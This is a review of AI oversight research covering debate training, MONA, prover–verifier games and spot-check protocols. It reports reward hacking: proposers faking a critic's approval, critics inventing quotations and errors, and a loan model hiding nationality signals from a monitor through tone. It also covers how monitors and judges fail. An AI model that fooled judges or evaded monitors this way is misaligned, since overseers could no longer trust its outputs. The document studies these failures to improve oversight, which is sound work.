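In 2023, Anthropic trained versions of Claude 2 to argue over questions about short stories that the judge couldn't read. Each question had two possible answers, and the model wrote a case for each. Training reinforced the argument the judge preferred and discouraged the other. Neither side saw the other's case, because earlier models had failed to engage with an opponent. Anthropic trained the judge on the correct answers at the same time.

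The judge's accuracy on new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%, compared with about 67% for a judge that saw no arguments. The debaters also got better at winning, but this didn't clearly make the judge more accurate. The gain seems to have come from training the judge, which requires questions with known answers.

In *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2025) also used debate to improve the judge. They trained a weak model with stronger debaters' arguments as context, then used its labels to train a strong model. This improved results on standard language benchmarks, but the result doesn't show what happens when the judge stays fixed and the debaters learn to exploit it.

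Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, kept the judge fixed and trained debaters based on Llama-3-8B to argue about stories hidden from the judge. The model wrote two versions of a speech, continued the debate from each one to the end, and learned to prefer the version that left the judge more confident in its side. Its win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%, and the judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points. Consultants trained in the same way became more persuasive, but the judge's accuracy did not improve.

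The next table shows where the advantage of debate came from. It gives the judge's accuracy averaged over different stages of training.

| What the judge read | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The case for one answer | 68% |
| The case for each answer separately, with the two scores averaged | 72% |
| Both cases together, written by consultants who couldn't see each other's | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Most of the improvement came from showing the judge evidence for both answers. Single-round debates, in which neither debater could reply, worked as well as two-round debates, so refutation, which is central to the 2018 argument, contributed little here. The debaters did learn the useful habit of quoting the story, and by the end of training they quoted 96% more words from it. The consultants quoted less and repeated themselves more.

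The judge in this experiment was a version of GPT-4-Turbo, a more capable model than the debaters, so its only disadvantage was having less information than they did. Both experiments also assigned each debater a side, so they rewarded models for defending false answers convincingly and couldn't test whether debaters would choose the true answer if they were free to pick.

### A Gemini model and its smaller judge

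In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues published an experiment without hidden text or assigned sides. A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class learned to play both proposer and critic on competition mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a frozen judge. Each debate had four steps:

1. The proposer reasons privately, then writes a solution with a final answer.
2. The critic reads the solution, reasons privately and writes a short critique.
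3. The judge reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and votes eight times on whether the final answer is right.
4. If a share r of the votes accept the answer, the proposer earns r and the critic earns 1 − r.

About half of each training batch trained the model to propose and half trained it to criticise. To train a turn, the system kept the earlier turns fixed, generated several versions of that turn and continued each one to a verdict. It then made the versions with higher rewards more likely.

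The researchers compared debate with RLAIF, which used the same judge without a critic, and with RLVR, which used a program to check the final answer. They expected RLVR to give a rough upper limit on performance. For debate and RLAIF, they used the correct answers only to measure progress.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone (RLAIF) | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic (debate) | 74.7% |
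| Answer checker (RLVR) | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer checker. The two-percentage-point difference is small and comes from three runs without a critic, four with one, and one RLVR run. The researchers calculated a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak, but acknowledged that this figure is too high because they treated several attempts at the same problem as independent.

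With the judge alone, accuracy fell as training continued past the peak, even though the reward kept rising, while with debate it stayed near its peak. This difference matters more than the peaks themselves because the researchers needed the correct answers to find them, and a developer working on questions without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

Training also stabilized. The researchers matched proposers and critics from slightly different stages of training to see whether later versions beat earlier ones. The critic stopped improving consistently after roughly a quarter of training, and the proposer after about 40%. The researchers saw no clear sign of the cycling that can keep opposing players from reaching an equilibrium.

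### How the judge lost track without a critic

To measure how well the verdicts tracked the truth, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient:

(TP · TN − FP · FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of right answers the judge accepts, TN the number of wrong ones it rejects, FP the number of wrong ones it accepts, and FN the number of right ones it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and one that guesses scores about 0.

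Suppose 70 out of 100 answers are right. At first, the judge accepts 63 of these and 9 of the 30 wrong ones, for a coefficient of 0.61. Later, it accepts 68 right answers and 24 wrong ones. The proposer is no better at mathematics, but its reward has risen from 0.72 to 0.92 and the coefficient has fallen to 0.29. The researchers counted such a fall as reward hacking. The coefficient fell steadily with the judge alone but stayed stable for much longer in debate.

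One late example from the runs without a critic shows how the proposer fooled the judge. A boss puts nine letters, one at a time, on top of a secretary's pile, and the secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. By lunch the secretary has typed letter 8, and the question is how many typing orders are possible for the remaining letters. The proposer assumed that letter 9 would come first after lunch and answered 128. But the secretary might have typed letter 9 before lunch, or letter 9 might arrive partway through the afternoon, so the right answer is 704.

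The solution then included an invented review by the absent critic, whom the prompt had called Bob: "The logic is sound. Bob can't find flaws." It also described the judge following the argument and agreeing with it. The judge accepted the answer. The proposer used this kind of impersonation about 90% of the time when it was 30% of the way through training, and almost always by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

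Two simpler changes failed to prevent reward hacking. Showing the judge two solutions and rewarding the one it preferred led to even faster reward hacking, because the judge's preference often depended on something other than correctness. Making the proposer write short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy and didn't stop the later decline.

### Critics that learned to quibble

In the main debate runs, the critic sometimes worked as intended in the 2018 proposal. One problem asked for the smallest possible value of an expression involving three positive numbers. The proposer found a lower limit and assumed that some set of numbers would reach it. The critic pointed out in under 100 words that none could. The judge worked through the algebra, confirmed the objection and rejected the answer.

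The critic was less helpful when the solution was right. The usual prompt called it an "Honest Broker" with a duty to the truth and told it to confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training, but rarely by the end. Instead, it objected to ambiguous wording, such as whether a problem allowed complex numbers, because even a weak objection could win one or two of the eight votes, each worth 0.125. The critic behaved the same way in some runs where the prompt told it to make the strongest case against the solution.

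The judge could usually resist these objections by checking the mathematics for itself. In one debate, the critic claimed that a correct solution to a problem about a geometric sequence was self-contradictory. The judge solved the equation again, tested both of the proposer's answers and rejected the claim.

### A weaker judge and one more reply

Kenton and colleagues also trained debaters against the weakened judge described earlier, which couldn't reason step by step. This judge had little chance of solving the problems itself, so it was a better test of whether debate could guide a judge.

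Critics responded by making up quotations from the solution, falsely claiming that the proposer had misread the problem, and using bold type and capital letters for emphasis. The judge was easily swayed, but its verdicts were still more reliable than without a critic, and they became more reliable again when the proposer could reply to the critique. With this reply, the proposer became nearly as accurate as under the normal judge with a single critique.

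The proposer also learned to use capital letters and accuse the critic in its replies, but the replies led the judge to pay more attention to the mathematics. The judge was less reliable than the normal judge with one critique, and its reliability declined at about the same rate. Kenton and colleagues suggested that the rate of decline may matter more than the starting level for keeping the proposer accurate. If so, developers might do better to use a mediocre judge that stays about as reliable throughout training than a good one that quickly gets worse.

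### Instructions to deceive

In another test, the researchers told the proposer to give a wrong answer and hide the mistake. Early in training, it gave answers that its own working didn't support, and sometimes revealed the instruction with remarks such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Later, it ignored the instruction and solved the problems properly. Its peak accuracy was similar to that of a proposer with normal instructions.

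This also happened without a critic, so debate wasn't needed to override the instruction. The benefit of debate was again that accuracy fell less after the peak. The rewards favoured solving the problem over inventing a convincing mistake. The experiment didn't test a deceptive goal learned in earlier training, which might be harder to remove than an instruction in a prompt.

The same pressure made critics less honest. Training overrode the instruction to lie when correct answers earned more reward, and the instruction to be fair when attacks did. With the weakened judge, the researchers also told some critics to bring about the wrong verdict. These critics kept inventing errors throughout training, and the judge believed them. The proposer's peak accuracy was about the same as in ordinary debate, but the verdicts were less reliable.

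### A critic with the last word

Kenton and colleagues contrasted their results with a concurrent experiment in which an open model, Qwen3-30B, played both proposer and critic. The judge was the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, and the problems came from MATH, an older and easier set of competition questions. In the longest version, the proposer gave a solution, the critic criticized it, the proposer replied, and the critic spoke again before the judge decided.

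The proposer became more accurate than one trained with the judge alone, though less accurate than one trained with correct answers. But after about 50 training steps, the judge's verdicts became much worse, mainly because it started rejecting correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. It often began by telling the judge that the solution looked correct, then called it wrong in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer respond.

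The last speaker has an advantage because nobody can answer a false statement made in the final turn. One possible remedy is for both sides to write their final statements at the same time. Another is to penalise the critic if the proposer shows that an attack is unfounded, but the game is then no longer zero-sum unless the proposer gains what the critic loses.

The proposer could still learn from a judge that rejected correct solutions, as the earlier model of an always-attacking critic predicts. If the judge accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones, correct solutions receive more reward on average.

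The experiment needs some caution, since it used one random seed and the researchers had refined the debate prompts more carefully than the baseline's. Still, three differences probably help explain why the judge did so much worse than in the Gemini experiment:

- **Task difficulty.** Qwen could already solve most of the problems and recognise correct solutions, so the researchers limited its reasoning to 768 tokens to leave room for improvement. As the proposer's solutions got better, the critic had fewer real mistakes to find and more to gain from inventing them. The Gemini model still got about a quarter of its problems wrong at its peak.
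- **The judge's ability.** When Qwen itself acted as judge, it also began to reject correct solutions, but more slowly. The weakened Gemini judge, by contrast, was easily taken in by bluffs. Results from both teams therefore suggest that a stronger judge helps.
- **Limits on the critic.** In early Gemini runs without a word limit, the critic also came to win almost every debate. Kenton and colleagues think that judge hacking is the default result of debate training unless developers restrict the players.

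Speaking last can't be the whole explanation, because the critic also spoke last in the main Gemini runs and the judge's verdicts were still fairly reliable. Both teams tried judges of different strengths, and Kenton and colleagues also ran debates with and without a word limit. But neither team compared all these factors in a single set-up, so their relative importance is unknown.

### Selecting critiques instead of training critics

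Arcadia Alignment, a research group that works on debate, approximated training in 2026 without changing any weights. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. In the longest version, it also wrote 20 replies to each critique. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, read each exchange and estimated the probability that the solution was right.

The researchers then used best-of-N sampling to imitate the effect of training. If someone draws n times at random from N solutions and keeps the one the judge likes best, the solution ranked k-th from the bottom is chosen with probability

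(k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ

With 50 solutions and ten draws, the top solution has about an 18% chance of selection, compared with 2% for a single draw. The same formula, with the ranking reversed, favours the critiques that hurt a solution most. The method first scores every solution against the selected critiques, then favours the solutions that score highest. This let the researchers increase the pressure on the proposer and critic separately.

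The experiments covered 28 questions of three kinds. On programming problems, selecting solutions the judge liked made the answers less accurate, although the judge accepted them more often. Adding a critic reversed this, and a reply from the proposer raised accuracy further. The reply also raised accuracy on coloured-grid puzzles, where selection by the judge alone had already raised it by about 20 percentage points. On formal proofs in Lean, a critic raised accuracy but a reply lowered it.

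Part of the benefit might have come from the extra text, so the researchers allowed the proposer an equivalent amount of thinking before it answered. Debate still did better on programming and grid puzzles, but extra thinking helped more on Lean proofs.

Selecting the most damaging critiques added nothing measurable on average. It helped on five of the ten programming questions, where only the stronger critiques gave an input on which the program appeared to fail. In one problem, a walker starts at the centre of a network and moves to a random neighbour at each step. The program must calculate the average number of steps to visit every point. For a centre with two neighbours, the proposed formula gave six steps.

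A weak critique also gave six, and the judge put the solution's chance of being right at 59%. A strong critique gave four, and the judge's estimate fell to zero. The correct average is five, because the walker reaches one neighbour on the first step and then needs four more steps on average to reach the other, since each attempt takes two steps and succeeds half the time. The strong critique was right to reject the formula, but its own answer was also wrong. A judge that accepts a number without checking it can reach the right verdict for a bad reason, and training would still reward the critic.

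A follow-up analysis found that critics helped mainly because the method averaged the judge's score over many critiques. Choosing the harshest critiques made little difference except on programming problems with replies. A single debate has only one critique, so it doesn't get the full benefit of averaging.

The result is hard to reconcile with the Gemini experiment, where preliminary runs with a frozen critic did no better than the judge alone. Kenton and colleagues concluded that the critic has to learn alongside the proposer. One possible explanation is that best-of-N only selects among solutions the model already writes, whereas reinforcement learning can teach a proposer new ways to fool any fixed critic. The best-of-N study was also too noisy to rule out a small benefit from a better critic, and its debaters could not reason privately to look for mistakes. The study shows that an ordinary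 critic can be useful, but it does not show that the critic could stay fixed through long training.

### Prover–estimator debate with small models

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train models with prover–estimator debate, in which a prover challenges the probabilities that an estimator gives to subclaims. Both models started from Llama-3.2-1B, which has about one billion parameters. They debated reading questions, and a larger model judged the last claim in each debate.

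For a subclaim with estimated probability p, the estimator's penalty was

(y − p)²

where y is 1 if the subclaim is true and 0 if it is false. An estimator that always says 0.5 therefore gets a penalty of 0.25. The prover earned rewards for finding the estimator's errors and for reaching the correct answer.

Neither role clearly improved. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, the prover's average reward was usually negative, and the prover remained almost identical to the original model. In a sample debate from a three-billion-parameter version, the subclaims were mostly unrelated to one another and the estimator's probabilities stayed close to 0.5. An eight-billion-parameter version did no better after four days of training.

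Guan and Hou attributed this to a structural mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what a model can learn in training, not merely to scale. Their evidence is too weak for that conclusion. They updated the prover only once every five rounds, over at most 100 rounds, so the main one-billion-parameter model received only about 20 updates. If the prover can't split a question into relevant subclaims, there is nothing useful for the protocol to reward.

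The experiment's reported limitations include small models, shallow debates and noisy verdicts. It also didn't test obfuscated arguments, the problem the protocol was meant to solve. It does show that a proof about equilibria doesn't provide a training method, and that researchers should check whether the model can produce coherent subclaims before trying again.

### Accurate proposers and dishonest critics

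The 2018 proposal predicted that both debaters would do best by telling the truth. The training experiments support part of this prediction, since under a weak judge, proposers became more accurate with a critic than without one. The prediction fails for the critic because of the reward design. In the original game, both sides could give the same true answer, but these critics earned rewards only when the judge rejected the solution, so a critic who honestly confirmed a correct answer would help the opponent win.

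The Gemini experiment used the same weights for both roles, so a model that learned to solve problems also learned to quibble and, with a weaker judge, to invent quotations. None of these experiments tested whether these habits spread to ordinary conversations. The accuracy figures wouldn't show this because they count only correct final answers, including those reached by faulty reasoning.

Kenton and colleagues also tested whether a critic could learn to help the judge if it was rewarded based on the correct answers. They kept the proposer fixed and rewarded the critic in two ways. When the critic only had to say whether a solution was right, it learned to do so reasonably well. When it had to convince the judge of the correct verdict, it improved slowly. The judge may have been too inconsistent to provide a clear signal, or too reluctant to change its mind. In either case, a model that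 can recognise the truth may still be unable to convince a weak judge of it, which is a problem for the claim that lies are harder to tell than to refute.

All these experiments used questions with known answers, mostly in mathematics, programming or reading comprehension. The researchers needed known answers to measure success, but such questions may also favour debate, because a judge can catch a false claim by redoing a calculation or checking a quotation. A judge has no similar way to check whether a three-year household survey is a good method for studying school meals.

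Another Gemini result suggests that mistakes on such questions could spread. When the researchers used only a fifth of the training problems, the proposer's mathematical skill carried over to new problems less well than its ability to win over the judge, possibly because each problem needs its own mathematics while one trick may fool the judge on all of them. If open-ended tasks work the same way, a model could learn to mislead the judge on many questions from training on a few where the judge is easily fooled.

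## Restoring human approval and readable reasoning, and the cost of restored oversight

Debate training uses an opponent to protect the judge, while amplification relied on a person who could follow the work and approved it as it went along. Researchers have tried to restore both the approval and the readable work, but in their experiments a model or a program often takes the person's place.

### Approval one step at a time

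Some reward hacking takes preparation. A bookkeeper might first choose which receipts an auditor will see, then report a profit that fits them. Neither act would succeed alone, and the first may look harmless.

MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, is a training method from Google DeepMind that removes the reward for such preparation. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a step gets credit for everything that follows it. If r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the rewards for successive steps, the credit for the first step is

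r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, reduced this to

r₁ + a₁

where a₁ is an overseer's estimate of how much the step will help later. The overseer makes the estimate without seeing what the step leads to. A step that sets up a later trick earns nothing from the trick, so training favours it only if the overseer already thinks it is a good idea. This turns Christiano's approval-direction into a training method.

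The simplest test was a grid puzzle called Camera Dropbox. A program earns one point for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 points for each move. The game ends when a camera sees a box go in, but if the program first blocks the camera with a box, it can push in both boxes and score twice. If the intended route takes 10 moves and the trick takes 30, they earn 0.90 and 1.70 points respectively, so ordinary training favours the trick. With MONA, the move that blocks the camera needs its own approval, and the approvals came from estimates based on a program that scores with one box.

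The other two tests used Gemini 1.5 Flash and had two steps each. In the coding test, the model wrote ten test cases for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another model graded the test cases for correctness but ignored how much of the problem they covered. Ordinary training led to correct but trivial test cases, such as ones that all had the same answer, and to programs that passed them without solving the problem. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward, but its programs did better on a hidden set of thorough tests. To leave room for improvement, the researchers had told the model at the start to act as a bad programmer, so the size of the gain may not carry over to normal use.

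In the loan test, the model summarised an application and then accepted or rejected it based on the summary alone. A monitoring model penalised references to nationality in the summary. The researchers built the data so that accepting was always right for Welsh applicants and always wrong for English ones. An applicant's income and expenses pointed to the right decision only about 70% of the time, which limited the accuracy of any model that ignored nationality.

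With ordinary training, the model beat that limit while the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. It had learned to signal nationality through tone. For a Welsh teacher, its summary called the loan small compared with her income. When the researchers changed only her nationality, to English, the summary warned that her low margin needed careful consideration. MONA's model stayed at about 70%, and changing the nationality didn't affect its decisions. The researchers once accidentally rewarded references to nationality, and the ordinary model still signalled it only through tone, so the monitor's penalty can't be the main reason the signals were hidden. Farquhar and colleagues thought the model had tended to avoid mentioning nationality even before training.

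### Where the approval comes from

MONA's protection depends on the overseer judging the step rather than its results. In a variant of the loan test, a frozen model made the decision after reading each summary, and the decision's score served as the approval. The model in training soon learned to signal nationality to the frozen one. Farquhar and colleagues pointed out that a prediction market could fail the same way. Traders who noticed the hidden signal would forecast a high score, and the overseer would approve the summary without knowing why.

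No person gave an approval in any of these experiments, and people couldn't practically give most of the approvals needed. If a task takes 200 steps and training uses 1,000 attempts, approving every step at one minute each would take more than 3,300 hours. A learned model would have to supply most approvals, as a model imitating the expert did in the 2018 amplification experiments.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tried this in the grid puzzle. In Google DeepMind's published data, a network with ordinary training exploited the blocked camera in 91.5% of games. A network trained with perfect approvals never did, and it played as intended in 99.9% of games. Heath replaced the perfect approvals with a score based on two learned predictions, the chance of intended play minus the chance of cheating. The best version also produced no cheating, but the network played as intended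 in only 11.9% of games and mostly failed to score. It had trained for 1,536 steps, versus about a million in the original, so longer training might help. But a network that rarely scores has few chances to cheat by scoring twice, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence that learned approvals are safe.

MONA also can't prevent a trick that takes only one step. In the coding test, a model could still write a program that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected answers. It could also mislead the overseer about its current step. And MONA only removes an incentive, so a model that picked up a harmful goal elsewhere might still pursue it over many steps.

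In Irving's interview with 80,000 Hours, the interviewer recalled a related argument by Rohin Shah, MONA's senior author, that models trained on tasks lasting a week or a month wouldn't learn to take over the world, because that would take longer. Irving called this completely wrong, because a model might write the plan in a week and then carry it out in parts that each take less than a week. He was objecting to relying on short tasks, not to MONA, which also requires approval for each step in training.

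A model trained with MONA can't learn a good strategy if the overseer doesn't see its value. Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA would have great difficulty producing a move like AlphaGo's Move 37 against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which top players first took for a blunder. They also proved that if the approvals correctly reflect how well an expert would do from each new position, the trained system does at least as well as the expert, and possibly better. How much better depends on the overseer's foresight.

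### Solutions that a small verifier can check

People can approve only work they can follow, and training a model for correct answers alone can make its work harder to follow. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a GPT-4-family model on school mathematics, using a program to check its answers. The model became more accurate, but it began solving each problem in several ways. Its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct made nearly twice as many mistakes as they did with less heavily trained models, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

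The remedy was a game between a large prover and a verifier that had used about a thousandth as much computation in its initial training. Each round had three stages:

1. The verifier learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using problems with known answers.
2. The prover practises two roles. When told to be helpful, it earns rewards for right solutions that the verifier rates highly. When told to be sneaky, it earns them for wrong solutions that the verifier rates highly.
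3. The new solutions join the verifier's training data, and the next round starts with fresh copies of both models.

In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover wrote that five times nine is 36. By the third, it gave Shawna's age as 3 × 5 and correctly calculated the rest to get 75. This mistake, misreading the question, is easier to miss than wrong arithmetic.

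Over several rounds, the sneaky prover took longer and longer to find wrong solutions that fooled the verifier. The contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions as accurately as those of the original model, even though the verifier was a model and no person had taken part in the training. But this training improved the prover's accuracy only about half as much as training for correct answers alone. Kirchner and colleagues called this loss a legibility tax.

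A weak verifier helped here because the prover had to write for a reader of limited ability. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read. When it was ten times smaller than usual, training became unstable and the prover was weak and hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues couldn't rule out that better settings would have fixed either problem. If the pattern is real, developers have a reason to choose a judge that is weaker than the model, but not far weaker.

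Like safety debate, the game has a weak judge and an adversary, but the verifier sees one solution at a time and no opponent rebuts it. The verifier also learns from known answers. On tasks without known answers, developers would have to hope that the model still writes clearly, and an experiment on one set of school problems can't show that it would. The evidence about people is uneven. The contractors found later sneaky solutions harder to judge, but that result came from a pilot study with design flaws.

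### Readable solutions and the reasoning behind them

A clear solution lets a reader check the answer but doesn't show how the model found it. Kirchner and colleagues warned that training a model's working notes to be readable might limit its accuracy and could encourage it to hide its intentions. They suggested leaving the notes alone and having a second model turn them into a clear solution.

Kim and Lee (2026) tested this with small models in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. A solver trained for correct answers got 57.0% of its math problems right. A translator then learned to rewrite the solver's solutions for a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier without changing the answers. The rewritten solutions were right 56.9% of the time, compared with 22.3% for a model trained in the ordinary prover–verifier game. The ordinary prover couldn't reason before writing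 its solution, which may explain part of that gap.

The legibility tax almost disappeared, but Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check. The translator keeps the solver's answer even when it is wrong, as it was for 43% of the problems, so a checker still has to catch those mistakes. If the solver reached a right answer for a worrying reason, a good translation might leave that reason out, so the method is much less useful for detecting deception than for approving answers.

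Training for other aims can also accidentally make a model's reasoning less readable. Irving told 80,000 Hours that in work by David Africa at the UK AI Security Institute, training models to behave more consistently made their written reasoning harder to read. A gentler method that only matched statistics across the model's different modes of behaviour avoided the problem.

### Checks that a person can carry out

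Readers who can't trust an explanation to show how a model works can still test the claim it supports. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* gives three conditions for such testing to be enough. Each check must have a known chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the model says to defend that claim. The person must carry out the checks reliably, and must decide beforehand how much evidence is enough to accept the claim.

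Suppose a model claims to have multiplied two large tables of numbers. Repeating the work could take a person days. A much shorter test multiplies both the original tables and the claimed result by a random list of zeros and ones. If the claimed result is wrong, the test detects the error at least half the time. A wrong result therefore has at most about a 3% chance of passing five tests and about a 0.1% chance of passing ten.

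More checks also give a person more chances to make a mistake. If the person does each test correctly 99% of the time, a correct result passes all five tests about 95% of the time, but all ten only about 90%. Tiredness makes this worse, because a person's fixed energy is split among more checks. The paper proves limits on both kinds of error and shows that several small checks can meet a target that one large check would miss with the same effort. The proof takes the person's reliability as given, so someone has to measure it for each task.

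Small checks don't always save work. In the paper's example of a conference schedule, an organiser picks a requirement at random, such as a speaker's available times, and checks it against the records. If one requirement out of 200 is violated, each check has a 1 in 200 chance of finding it. The organiser would need about 600 random checks for a 95% chance of finding the violation, but only 200 to go through the whole list. Random checks save time when a false claim leaves errors in many places or, as with the multiplication, when one test can detect an error anywhere.

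The method covers only claims that are definitely true or false, and it hasn't been tested with people. In simulations where a second model did the checking, answers that survived without revision were more accurate than the rest for only some pairs of models. The paper cites earlier experiments in which each human judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges' verdicts on individual steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

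### What the accuracy figures are measured against

Restoring oversight can reduce accuracy, require more computation or human time, or rule out some tasks. How much accuracy falls depends heavily on the baseline used for comparison.

| Method | Change in accuracy | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| MONA, coding | Better on the hidden tests, worse on the measured reward | Ordinary training with the same rewards |
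| MONA, loans | Lower, at about 70% | Ordinary training, which used nationality |
| Prover–verifier game | 20 points lower (60% against 80%) | Training for correct answers only |
| Translator | 0.1 points lower | The solver without a translator |
| Debate training | 2.1 points higher at the peak | The same judge without a critic |
| Debate training | 2.6 points lower at the peak | A program that checks the answers |

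In the coding test, MONA improved accuracy because ordinary training had optimized for passing trivial tests. In the loan test, MONA's decisions were less accurate when measured against the data, because they ignored nationality, as the task required.

The two rows for debate describe the same trained models. Using debate in place of an answer checker would reduce accuracy, but a developer who has no checker would gain accuracy from debate. That gain would probably be more than two points, because debate also stayed accurate for longer.

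### Computation, human time and tasks ruled out

Debate training was slower than training with the judge alone. Kenton and colleagues used a quarter of the learning rate and spent about half of each batch on the critic, and the proposer took more steps to reach its peak. If progress per step fell in proportion to the learning rate, the lower rate alone would quadruple the steps needed. Training both roles on one set of weights also lets them interfere with each other's learning. Separate weights would avoid this but double the memory. Kenton and colleagues added that debate makes the software more complex and the training harder to run.

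Arcadia Alignment reported that its best-of-N study needed about 52,500 calls to the debating model for each question, which cost roughly $500, plus about $3 for judging. Most of the calls were used to write 20 replies to every critique. Writing 20 responses to each reply would have taken another million calls and cost about $10,000.

This is the price of a research method. Using debate itself, with one solution, one critique and one reply, would cost about three cents at the study's average of about one cent per call. The real price could be higher, because the researchers had switched off the model's private reasoning to save money. It could be lower if a developer leaves out the later speeches. In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, a full debate took about seven model calls, counting the judge. A shorter version with an answer, one critique and a verdict took three calls, and its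 verdicts were about as good.

None of these studies measured how much human time a complete system would need. The contractors' limit of 45 seconds per solution allows 80 solutions an hour, but those were school mathematics problems. Checking a long research plan could take days, and MONA would also need a judgement on each step as the work went on. Shorter steps make it harder for a model to do damage before the next approval, but they require more approvals.

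These totals don't include the work that each method rules out. MONA excludes plans whose value the overseer can't foresee. The prover–verifier game needs known answers and a subject in which people can explain their conclusions. Kirchner and colleagues gave face recognition as an example that fails the second condition, since people do it easily but can't say how. In Google DeepMind's debates, the 150-word limit ruled out longer critiques, which Kenton and colleagues said could plausibly have helped the judge. Judges most need help with subtle flaws in long arguments, which are also the flaws that 150 words are least likely to be enough to explain.

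### Who would accept slower training

Irving expects that aligned models may be slower and more expensive to train than unaligned ones. He told 80,000 Hours that developers might be able to use algorithms that are "2–10x slower" during a temporary pause of at least a few months, when companies could move resources from capabilities to safety. He thought this would be hard in an all-out race between laboratories, but that even a little government pressure to coordinate might be enough.

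A training run that normally takes three months would take six months at half speed and two and a half years at a tenth of the speed. A pause of a few months could therefore cover the lower end of Irving's range, but it could cover the upper end only if developers used the slower method for part of the training or on a smaller model.

Irving thought the agreement of fewer than ten people, including the heads of the laboratories and the leaders of a couple of countries, could be enough for a slowdown. He said none of the laboratory heads wanted to hear the case for slowing down unilaterally. He found their reply, that everyone should slow down together, partly reasonable but also "very kind of convenient".

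In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues, who work at an AI laboratory, advised developers not to use MONA, one of the most restrictive methods, on the systems of the time. They thought the models were too weak and the stakes too low to justify the loss of performance, and recommended improving monitoring first. They made an exception for developers who can't tolerate even rare hidden failures and don't trust their monitor to catch them all. Models have become far more capable since then, so the same reasoning may no longer support the advice. In 2026, Irving said developers should slow down now.

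Another reason not to use slower methods is the belief that good behaviour will carry over to stronger models. Irving says he has disagreed with Dario Amodei, now the chief executive of Anthropic, about this since 2018 or 2019. By Irving's account, Amodei expected a model trained on good behaviour to keep behaving well as developers scaled it up. If Amodei is right, much of the protection that slower methods offer is unnecessary. Irving is less confident, because all the evidence comes from models that people can still supervise.

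Kenton and colleagues challenge the assumption that oversight must put a developer at a disadvantage. They argue that keeping accuracy at its peak is useful in itself when there is no answer key. A company could then adopt debate to get a better product, without waiting for a pause. The argument is strongest for tasks that no program can check. But the experiment used mathematics, where checking answers with a program gave better results, so a developer would have no reason to choose debate.

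It is harder to persuade companies to use MONA, even where it improves the work. In the coding test, MONA earned a lower measured reward than ordinary training, and only the hidden tests showed that its programs were better. A company without such tests would see only the lower reward, and a competitor using ordinary training would appear to be ahead.
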